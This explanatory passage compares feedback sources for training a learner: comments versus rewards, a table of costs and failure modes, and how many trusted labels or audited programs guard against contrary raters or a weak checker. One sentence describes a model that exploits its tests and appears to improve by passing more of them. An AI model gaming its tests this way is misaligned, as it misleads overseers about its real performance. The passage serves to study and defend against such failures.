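Comments can be far more useful than rewards once the learner can interpret them. Suppose a solution has five steps with ten options each, and a reward only shows whether the whole solution is right. By Xu and colleagues' measure, the difficulty of learning scales with the number of possible solutions, 10⁵ = 100,000. If each comment identifies the first wrong step, the difficulty scales with the number of options times the number of steps, 10 · 5 = 50. If the comment also corrects that step, it scales with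 the number of steps, 5.

### What each source costs and how it fails

| Source of the sign | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels | About 15 for each separate sign, and more if the feedback is noisy | The labeller and the user have different standards |
| List of possible tasks | Extra actions to tell the tasks apart | The list includes the reverse of the true task, or omits the true one |
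| Majority of raters | Several people with the same goal and an agreed way to answer | Contrary raters outnumber reliable ones |
| Automatic checker | Building it and measuring its mistakes | It passes some wrong answers more often than right ones |
| Verifier for comments | Prior knowledge of the user's language | The user's words don't have their usual meaning |

Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. Two symmetric tasks end up with equal scores, so the machine can detect that it needs another kind of action. With a contrary majority, training looks normal because the learned rewards fit most of the ratings. A model that exploits its tests appears to improve because it passes more and more of them.

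A designer can protect against a contrary majority by adding a few trusted labels. The ratings already determine how the raters relate to each other, so there is only one sign to settle for the whole group. If either the learned rewards or their opposite would agree with 90% of the trusted comparisons, 15 comparisons are enough to choose between them. Hosseini and colleagues leave the use of such outside information to future work.

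Auditing a weak checker takes more labels. If J is 0.1 and the designer uses equal numbers of correct and wrong programs, the margin is 0.05, so confirming that J is positive takes about 920 programs. The designer would also have to repeat the audit during training, with programs from the current model.
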